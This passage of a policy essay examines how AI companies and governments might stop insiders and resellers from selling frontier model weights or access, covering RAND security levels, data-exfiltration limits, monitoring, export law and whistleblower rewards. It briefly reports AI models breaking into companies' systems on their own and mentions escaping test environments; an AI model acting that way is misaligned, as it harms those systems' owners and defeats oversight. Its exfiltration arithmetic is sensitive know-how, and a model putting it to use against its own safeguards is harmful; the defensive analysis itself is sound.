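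The new levels add to the old ones. A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. Ideas are harder to guard because they are in code, chat messages and people's memories. The main defence is to divide them up so that few employees know a whole method.

### Fewer people and a second signature

The simplest control is to give fewer people access. At level 3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits what comes out, 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 copy them. If one person in 10,000 sells each year, the chance that a group of 20 includes a seller in a given year is about 0.2%. This control works best against opportunists, who would sell the weights if they came across them but wouldn't break in to get them.

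Some of RAND's experts said weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A partial solution is to let researchers use the model without being able to read its weights, for example by sending it text and getting back only its answer.

Two-person approval is meant to stop a seller who acts alone. RAND would require it for any change to sensitive code, with no emergency override that lets one person skip it. Copying the full weights would need several approvals, including one from a senior executive. At level 4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights would also have to wait at least 24 hours, so that someone who has taken over two employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

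The second person has to read what they are approving. Suppose reviewers approve one request in ten without reading it. A seller who disguises a theft as routine work and tries ten times then has a 65% chance of getting at least one request approved unread, unless the refusals make somebody suspicious. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping requests few enough for reviewers to read each one carefully.

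### How long a theft takes

Model weights are unusual among secrets because the file is so large, so a company can slow down a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. A 2-terabyte file takes about 4.4 hours to leave at 1 gigabit a second and about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

RAND suggests a much stricter limit for researchers who run their own code on the weights. Their total output would have to stay under 1% of the file's size a year, which for this file is about 5,000 bits a second.

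| What leaves | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 1% of the weights a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 100 years |
| Compressed weights, 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 25 years |
| 1,200 documents of 1 megabyte each | 10 seconds | 2.7 hours | 22 days |
| An exploit of 1 megabyte | Under a second | 8 seconds | 26 minutes |

A thief can use a compressed copy of the weights. If the company stores each weight as 16 bits, the thief can round it to 4 bits and still have a model that works fairly well. Part of the file may also be enough for some dangerous uses. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that a useful copy is a tenth of the file's size or less. For a 2-terabyte file, that would be 200 gigabytes, which a thief could send out in under 19 days at 1 megabit a second.

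The limit also has to apply to everyone's combined total. In another of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may take out 1 gigabyte a month. One researcher would need more than 40 years to steal the compressed copy, but 50 working together would need ten months.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4, including limits on outgoing data. RAND's experts disagreed about how useful such limits are and how much they hamper legitimate work. For its security level 4, RAND suggests capping all data leaving a protected site at about 5% of the weights' size a year. For a 2-terabyte model, that is roughly 3,200 bytes a second, or 800 tokens a second at four bytes each. A company with millions of customers sends out far more text. It could spread the work over many sites, but each site would hold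 another copy of the weights to guard.

The table also shows that these limits do little to protect short secrets. Ding could have sent out his 1,200 documents in under three hours at 1 megabit a second if they averaged a megabyte each. A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying out a portable drive, as Williams did, so RAND also wants companies to disable USB ports and ban personal devices near the weights. These measures don't stop an engineer from memorising a method and explaining it to a new employer.

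Data limits also don't stop people from selling access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The dates suggest this was the incident Bloomberg reported in April. Nobody took weights. Anthropic learned about the access only through an outside tip, then cut it off within 90 minutes.

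### Keeping weights encrypted in use

Companies can encrypt weights in storage, but the chips normally have to decrypt them to run the model. A technician with control of the server could then copy the decrypted weights from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to stop that technician, who might work for a cloud company rather than the AI company.

The chip has a sealed area that creates its own key and never releases it. Only code that the company has checked and signed can run inside. That code decrypts the weights and sends out only the answers it produces. A seller would have to get malicious code signed, so this control also depends on approval by two people.

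RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but in 2024 the version for AI chips was not ready for everyday use and did not protect against physical tampering. Progress since then is hard to judge from outside. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), one candidate project in February 2026 was a study of whether the company could use confidential computing throughout research and development. The two projects under way by April were on other subjects.

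### Vetting and watching staff

At level 3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. Repeating the checks is sensible because people can change after they are hired, as Williams apparently did, and a later check might reveal new debts or unexplained wealth. At level 4, RAND cites the US military's Personnel Reliability Program, for people who work with nuclear weapons, as the example to follow. RAND also suggests occasional integrity tests, though it concedes that nobody is sure how well these predict dishonesty. Some kinds seem to deter it.

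Secret logs don't deter sellers, so RAND recommends telling employees that the company monitors their use of the weights. But some monitoring should stay hidden so an insider can't plan around all of it. At level 4, records travel over a one-way link to a separate network where nobody can edit them. This would have made it harder for someone with Williams's access to hide what he did.

A company can also plant a fake copy of the weights and raise an alarm if anyone opens it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open the file, so the alarm should give far fewer false warnings than software that searches billions of ordinary uploads. But RAND notes that many experts consider decoys ineffective. A careful seller who already works with the real weights would not need to open a fake.

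An insider-risk team combines the logs with what colleagues have noticed. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, others had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest. That is a good reason to make it easy for staff to report concerns. But the figure doesn't show that such behaviour is a reliable sign of theft, because it leaves out honest employees who behaved the same way.

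Anthropic's page about its safety policy (2026) lists many of these controls among plans the company published in October 2024. The controls include approval by several people, temporary access to weights, an insider-risk programme, fake weights and sweeps for listening devices. Anthropic called the plans non-binding.

### What companies promise about insiders

Anthropic's main security standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3, which is different from RAND's level 3), does not cover all insiders. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided in May 2025 to exclude "sophisticated insiders" and insiders working for a state. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control.

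The 2025 policy counted insiders as sophisticated if they had lasting access, or could request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. These insiders are the people best placed to sell the weights. The wording also left open to dispute whether staff at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models were insiders. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but it still promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for its current models, so the minimum it guarantees probably still excludes protection against sophisticated insiders.

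Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the biological danger it had in mind came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through people tricking the model than through theft. Second, it said few employees were capable of stealing a model, so they added little to the risk. The first argument is reasonable, but a single theft could also give many people access if the buyer posted the weights online. Models have also become much better at hacking since May 2025, which gives a buyer more reason to pay.

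Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger measures for more capable models. Once AI can automate AI research, it says, developers should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the most access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. The controls would cover everyone up to the chief executive, and security against outsiders would roughly meet RAND's level 4. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, because competitors might not follow them.

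Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. Its September 2025 framework recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it. A model with dangerous biological abilities could therefore meet the recommendation without any defence designed to stop insiders. Google may well do more in practice, especially since Ding's theft.

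OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls for strict access limits, monitoring and independent security audits once a model reaches its "High" level of capability. Unlike RAND, it doesn't set numerical limits on how many people may copy the weights or how much data may leave.

No published outside audit appears to rate a frontier company against RAND's levels. A speaker in an undated FAR.AI talk, *Security*, said that companies' levels were not public and that some researchers still kept weights on laptops, which would fail level 2. Anthropic promises a third-party review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. The company must get an outside review of its regular risk reports in only two cases. The first is when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The second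 is when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review.

For now, outsiders mostly depend on what companies choose to disclose. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's risk report revealed an eleven-month gap in its filters that the company had not noticed earlier. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) found the document mildly reassuring overall, assuming Anthropic had not left out the worst. An outside auditor could check that assumption.

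### What the controls cost honest staff

Strict security slows research. RAND notes that many popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work would break its level 3 rules because they need full access to the weights. This would affect some people who are trying to make the models safer. RAND also recommends a security team of at least 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger, which would mean 250 people at a company of 5,000.

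The highest levels would change daily work more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting ideas from the most capable states could require isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel and conversations. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) says it has built prototype isolated environments to measure how much they would reduce productivity. It has not yet given a figure, and it plans to run some models in isolation soon.

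Anthropic also wants to have comprehensive records of its critical AI development work by January 2027, and to have AI search them for concerning behaviour by people and other AI systems. It calls this "eyes on everything". Such a system might have detected that Ding's laptop and badge were on different continents. It would also raise many false alarms. If one employee in 10,000 sells AI capabilities each year, a company of 5,000 has one seller every two years on average. Over those two years, software that wrongly flags 1% of honest staff a year would flag about 100 honest employees.

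Some of those employees may be collecting evidence that the company is breaking its safety promises. A whistleblower can look much like a thief, since both may read files outside their own project and contact outsiders. Anthropic lets staff anonymously report breaches of its safety policy, promises to protect them from retaliation and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. These promises are useful, but it is hard to believe in anonymity when the employer records which documents each person opens. An outside body that received reports directly would help, provided employees could contact it without using the company's systems.

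Secrecy also leaves fewer people able to notice a problem. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed its promise to share fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The others still get a lightly redacted version. The change protects sensitive details from a possible seller, but fewer colleagues can check the company's reasoning.

Vetting can turn into suspicion of people from particular countries, but nationality is a poor guide to who will sell. Robert Hanssen, an American FBI agent who spied for Moscow, said he did it purely for money, and Williams came from a close American ally. Even if employees from one country were ten times as likely to sell as others, and 1 in 1,000 of them did so each year, the other 999 would not. The worry has some basis, because governments do pressure citizens to cooperate by threatening their relatives. But companies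 would do better to ask everyone about debts, outside payments and threats, and to help employees whose families are under pressure, since people who expect to lose their jobs for reporting a threat have a strong reason to hide it.

### Managers who can override the rules

Most of these controls depend on the honesty of the people running them. Williams had authority over the inquiry into his own thefts. A chief executive can usually replace a security chief who refuses a request.

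At level 4, RAND recommends giving the security team enough power to resist other managers and telling staff how to report a senior official to the FBI. At Anthropic, complaints about the officer in charge of its safety policy can go to a board member. Companies could apply the same principle to model weights by requiring one approval from someone the requester can't fire or promote.

Companies may have little time to set up these controls. Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. At that point, its recommended controls on everyone up to the chief executive would apply. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. It has since made progress on prototypes, but it focused mostly on measuring lost productivity and left the matching physical security for later.

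## Laws meant to stop the sale of AI capabilities

Companies can rewrite their own rules about insiders, as Anthropic did in May 2025. Laws are harder to change, and they also apply to brokers and buyers, whom no employer controls. In Becker's terms, a law can raise the penalty for selling or the chance of being caught. It can also remove the opportunity to sell, for example by requiring suppliers to check their customers. The United States already has severe penalties, but most of its measures for catching sellers or removing opportunities to sell are bills, unfinished rules or voluntary promises.

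### Penalties

| Offence under US law | Longest prison term per count | Where prosecutors have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | 10 years | Williams and Ding |
| Economic espionage | 15 years | Ding, until the judge overturned those convictions |
| Wilful breach of export controls | 20 years | The Supermicro case |
| Passing national defence information to a foreign government | Life, or death in some cases | No known case involving a frontier model |

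For export violations, the Commerce Department can also impose a civil penalty of up to twice the deal's value without proving that the seller broke the law on purpose. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to the Chinese company Huawei.

Courts can impose sentences far below the maximum. Williams could have received 20 years for his two counts and got just over seven years. Ding was convicted on seven theft counts and got less than one year. A higher maximum would probably have changed little for either man. Research on other crimes also gives little support for longer sentences. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found much better evidence that the likelihood of capture deters people than that longer sentences do.

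The laws also have gaps. A private company's model weights would not usually count as national defence information, and economic espionage requires proof about a foreign government, which Ding's prosecutors lacked. It is unclear whether trade-secret law covers distillation, in which nobody takes a file. An article in War on the Rocks argues that trade-secret law fits distillation better than copyright does, because American copyright law does not protect text without a human author. It answers the objection that a public chatbot is hardly secret by pointing out that customers have to log in, pay and accept terms.

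Trade secret law lets people work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, and a company accused of distillation could use this as a defense. But the law also counts misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, and Anthropic says the distillers used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

### Whether selling access counts as an export

Shipping a server out of the United States is an export, but renting out remote access to the same server usually is not, because the Commerce Department has long treated rented computing power as a service. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control such rentals, but the bill does not appear to have become law.

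For now, the department can restrict rentals through the licences it grants for chips. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes a rule with licence conditions that restrict remote use of exported hardware by users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is based in one of them. The conditions don't cover smuggled chips or chips that never needed a licence.

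It is harder to say whether an AI company exports anything when it gives a person abroad access to a model, a question raised in Harvard Law Review. When that person sends a prompt and gets a reply, the weights stay on the company's server and only text crosses the border. Sending the text might well be an export if it contained controlled technical information, such as the design of a missile part, but help with an ordinary program is much harder to describe as one.

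In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to two of its models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to models and access to them. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, apparently before any court had ruled on it, so it is still unsettled whether such controls are legal.

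Whether answering a prompt counts as an export matters because the US government usually restricts foreign companies through the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers need a licence to export controlled goods, software or technology to a company on the list. If answering a prompt is not an export, a listed company could still use an American chatbot. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies it accuses of ties to the Chinese military, but that list doesn't stop such sales either. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* relays a Financial Times investigation in which OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supply Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, whose parent companies are all on the Pentagon's list. These sales are legal, while the resellers in Haidian have to hide from OpenAI to serve local programmers.

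### Acting against resellers

Feldman and two co-authors think the US government can already act against resellers of Claude and ChatGPT. They note that the resellers advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, an American company, so a US court could easily order at least some of the advertising removed.

Several laws could apply, depending on how the reseller got the accounts. Selling stolen logins can be access-device fraud, which carries up to 10 or 15 years in prison. Opening accounts under false names to get free credit might be wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years. Sharing a subscription that somebody paid for honestly is mainly a breach of contract, and in 2021 the Supreme Court made it harder to treat misuse of authorised access as hacking. Prosecutors would therefore do better to start with sellers whose accounts are stolen or fake, who probably also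 charge the least.

Other proposals target the companies that buy. An article in Just Security recommends escalating in phases against those behind distillation, using the Entity List, a new sanctions order, and a list that bars Americans from investing in certain Chinese companies. The investment ban could hurt Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York. But Uren notes that in June the US government was reportedly about to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List and held back to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. If it will not list DeepSeek, threatening to list smaller firms one by one may be a weak deterrent.

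Lists of names also go out of date. The Atlantic Council, drawing on its research into the spyware trade, argues that companies change their structure faster than governments update their lists. It urges policies that cover the whole market, including resellers and subsidiaries. That is sensible where other businesses quickly replace a relay that has been shut down. But such policies would also cover more people who have done nothing harmful, so the penalties for small resellers would need to be mild.

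Some sellers of AI capabilities are American companies that operate openly. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that US firms are selling Chinese developers data that improves the developers' models, and that the government could stop them with existing law. Such a ban would be easier to enforce than a ban on relays, because the sellers are in the United States and keep financial records.

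### Paying people to report smugglers

Rewards make offenders more likely to be caught by giving insiders a reason to expose a scheme. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay people who report chip smuggling 10–30% of the resulting fines. It does not appear to have become law.

Suppose a warehouse manager helps to smuggle $100 million of servers and receives $200,000 for keeping quiet. He thinks he has a 5% chance of being caught, which would cost him $2 million, so silence is worth $100,000 to him ($200,000 minus an expected loss of $100,000). If the government later collected a $50 million fine, the smallest reward under the bill would be $5 million. Even if he thought he had only a one in ten chance of receiving it, reporting would be worth $500,000. To keep him quiet, the smugglers would have to triple his pay to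 $600,000, and do the same for every other helper who could report them.

The more insiders a seller needs, the more likely it is that one of them will report the sale. Prosecutors say that Sun planned for about 100 workers to help with the dummy servers in August 2025. If each had understood what was happening and had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would have been 63%.

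The example leaves out fear of revenge and of prison. The US Securities and Exchange Commission runs a similar program for financial crime and does not pay people convicted over the conduct they report. If chip rewards followed the same rule, a manager deeply involved in the crime might get nothing, and the forklift driver would be more likely to come forward.

Some evidence suggests that rewards encourage people to report fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the large frauds it studied in American health care, where people who report fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered. In other industries the figure was 14%. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

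A share of the fine is a poor incentive for whistleblowers when the fine is small or can't be collected. A shell company may have no money left, and courts often fine individual thieves very little. Ding's fine was at most $25,000, so a 30% share would be at most $7,500, which is hardly enough to risk a career for. A reward for reporting stolen weights would therefore have to be a fixed sum.

### Chips that report where they are

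The Chip Security Act, another bill from 2025, would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Exporters would also have to tell the government if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere else.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. If the server is in Bangkok, the chip can't be in China, which is about 800 kilometres away at its nearest point. A smuggler can delay a reply to make the chip look farther away but can't make it look nearer.

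The dummy servers at Company-1 would have failed this test because they were empty cases with no key. A weekly check could also have revealed missing chips within days, although Company-1 might have said the servers weren't responding because they were not yet plugged in. The checks would not recover a chip, cover chips already sold without the feature, or stop someone skilled enough to extract a chip's key. No large trial appears to have measured how often the checks fail.

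Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install. An honest data centre might find it useful, but a smuggler would not install it, so a law or a condition of sale would have to require it.

### Protecting employees who report problems

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (METR (2025)), took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the authorities or a manager, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. That leaves out most of the engineers who might notice a colleague copying files.

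Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report problems internally, and must tell their officers and directors about the reports every quarter. The law does not require them to show a report to an officer or director it accuses. Trenchant had no such separation when someone who answered to Williams investigated his thefts.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties", a phrase that covers insiders. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The act sets no minimum standard for this protection, so a company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

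The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further by covering contractors as well as employees and protecting people who report security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. It could have protected an employee who warned Google that its monitoring software missed pasted notes. The bill does not appear to have passed. Neither measure offers a reward, so they make speaking up less risky but give a conspirator little reason to do it.

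### Checking who rents computing power

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would have had to record names, addresses and means of payment, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

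The department took comments until April 2024 but does not appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. An order from his first term that authorised the identity checks remained in force, so the department could have finished that part of the rule.

The rule would have covered customers who rent computers to run their own software. Someone who sends questions to Claude is not clearly doing that, so the rule might have had little effect on relays. It would have been more useful against a malicious actor who had bought stolen weights and needed somewhere to run them.

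A study of company formation gives reason to doubt that rules requiring sellers to identify their customers work without inspections. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies. Under international standards, these firms were supposed to identify their clients, but nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none.

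A check at the border also comes too late if the buyer is already inside the country. FDD (2026) points out that Chinese firms operating in the United States can freely buy advanced American chips there, which encourages smugglers to set up front companies. In one case, prosecutors say Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers originating in China to help fund illegal exports, and that its owner and others falsified the shipping papers (Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*). A seller who had asked where the money came from might have stopped the sale.

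### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The June 2026 order was the US government's most drastic attempt to prevent misuse of a model by restricting access to it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. According to a person close to the company, the government had helped test the model and approved its release (teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreigners access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence.

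The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)).

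Officials feared that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or elsewhere could obtain the models (Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The letter contained no evidence that any had done so. The Verge reported, according to GovConWire, that the immediate worry was a way to bypass the models' safeguards. If so, the episode was mainly about misuse by ordinary customers. Nobody has publicly connected it to a sale.

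The legal basis was an "is informed" notice, which requires one company to get a licence for something the published rules do not otherwise restrict. Such notices take effect without public consultation. On 18 June members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the process the export-control statute requires before the government treats a model as an "emerging technology" (Rep. Liccardo's office (2026)). That process includes public notice and a review by other agencies. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no review had taken place and none was required (S&P Global (2026)).

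Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. In late June he let a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, among other commitments (DW), and to give the government more access to models before release.

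The shutdown was a blunt measure by Anderljung and Hazell's test. It stopped every misuse of the two models and every legitimate use, so its Targetedness Ratio was 1. It was worthwhile only if the misuses would have done more harm than the legitimate uses would have done good. That could be true of a model that many people were about to use for disastrous attacks, but the government published nothing to suggest it was true of Fable 5.

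Even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have been a poor defence against insiders. It would have cut off thousands of honest foreigners but not an American employee who wanted to sell access. The power behind the order could still be useful if the government knew of a specific sale in progress, because the government can act within hours.

### Security duties in Europe

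The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to have adequate cybersecurity for the models and the hardware they run on. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Working groups chaired by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its safety and security chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta refused, but the act still applies to it.

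Companies that sign the security chapter must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. The chapter calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could access unreleased weights, training in spotting insider threats, encryption of stored weights, and outside security reviews. It goes further than SB 53, because a company can't comply by publishing a plan that ignores the threat from its own staff. But it leaves much to the company's judgement and doesn't include RAND's limits on how many people may copy the weights.

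Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers under the EU AI Act up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine for poor protection of model weights appears to have been made public, so it is too early to judge the effect.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

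Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, including whether the models break into systems on their own. An internal team will check that these controls work, an outside auditor will test them, and an independent committee of the board will receive the results. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The board committees aim to meet by the same January date. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

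Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord in detail but mentions no duty concerning insiders, theft or model weights. The accord is about what models might do, which is understandable after several of them broke into real companies' systems over the summer. Auditors who check whether a model can escape its test environment could also check whether an employee can take its weights, and the companies could add that to the auditors' contracts this month. Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres host other companies' models, did not sign the accord.

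### Sellers abroad and trade that moves elsewhere

Many sellers, including the owner of Operation Zero, are out of reach of American police, as are many resellers at the end of the chip trade. C4ADS (2026) found contracts in which Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American chips for about $1.7 million, often from local resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. But such sellers depend on earlier suppliers, such as Williams or a server distributor, who are often within reach, so laws can do more about the suppliers than about the final sellers.

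Another objection is that the trade will move rather than stop, which fits what Qian writes about the relays. An article in Lawfare adds that blacklists, sanctions and prosecutions restrict what goes into China's AI industry but don't reduce demand, while Chinese cities compete to offer developers subsidies.

However, displacement is rarely complete. If a law blocks 60% of sales and half of the blocked buyers find another seller, it still prevents 30% of sales. Buyers who switch to something worse, such as an older open-weight model, also get less than they wanted.

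In the longer term, restrictions may encourage China to build its own alternatives. A separate article in Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. It suggests that American restrictions may have sped up this growth. That is possible, but the models' low prices would attract OpenRouter's customers anyway, and China had plenty of other reasons to build its own AI industry. If the article is right, this is a serious drawback of the restrictions, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a malicious actor who has downloaded it.

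Privacy is a stronger objection to identity checks than to location checks on chips. A location check can show which country a chip is in without revealing who uses it or for what, if the law forbids the chip's maker from collecting anything else. An identity check creates a store of passport images and photographs, which insiders can also sell, as Coinbase's bribed support staff did. A law could reduce this risk by requiring companies to delete the images once they have confirmed a customer's identity.

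Legislators could spare most honest users the strictest checks by applying them only to large customers. A rule covering only customers who rent more than 1,000 advanced chips would exempt nearly every student and small business but still cover companies training a large model. Like most identity checks, it would miss a hacker using a single stolen account.
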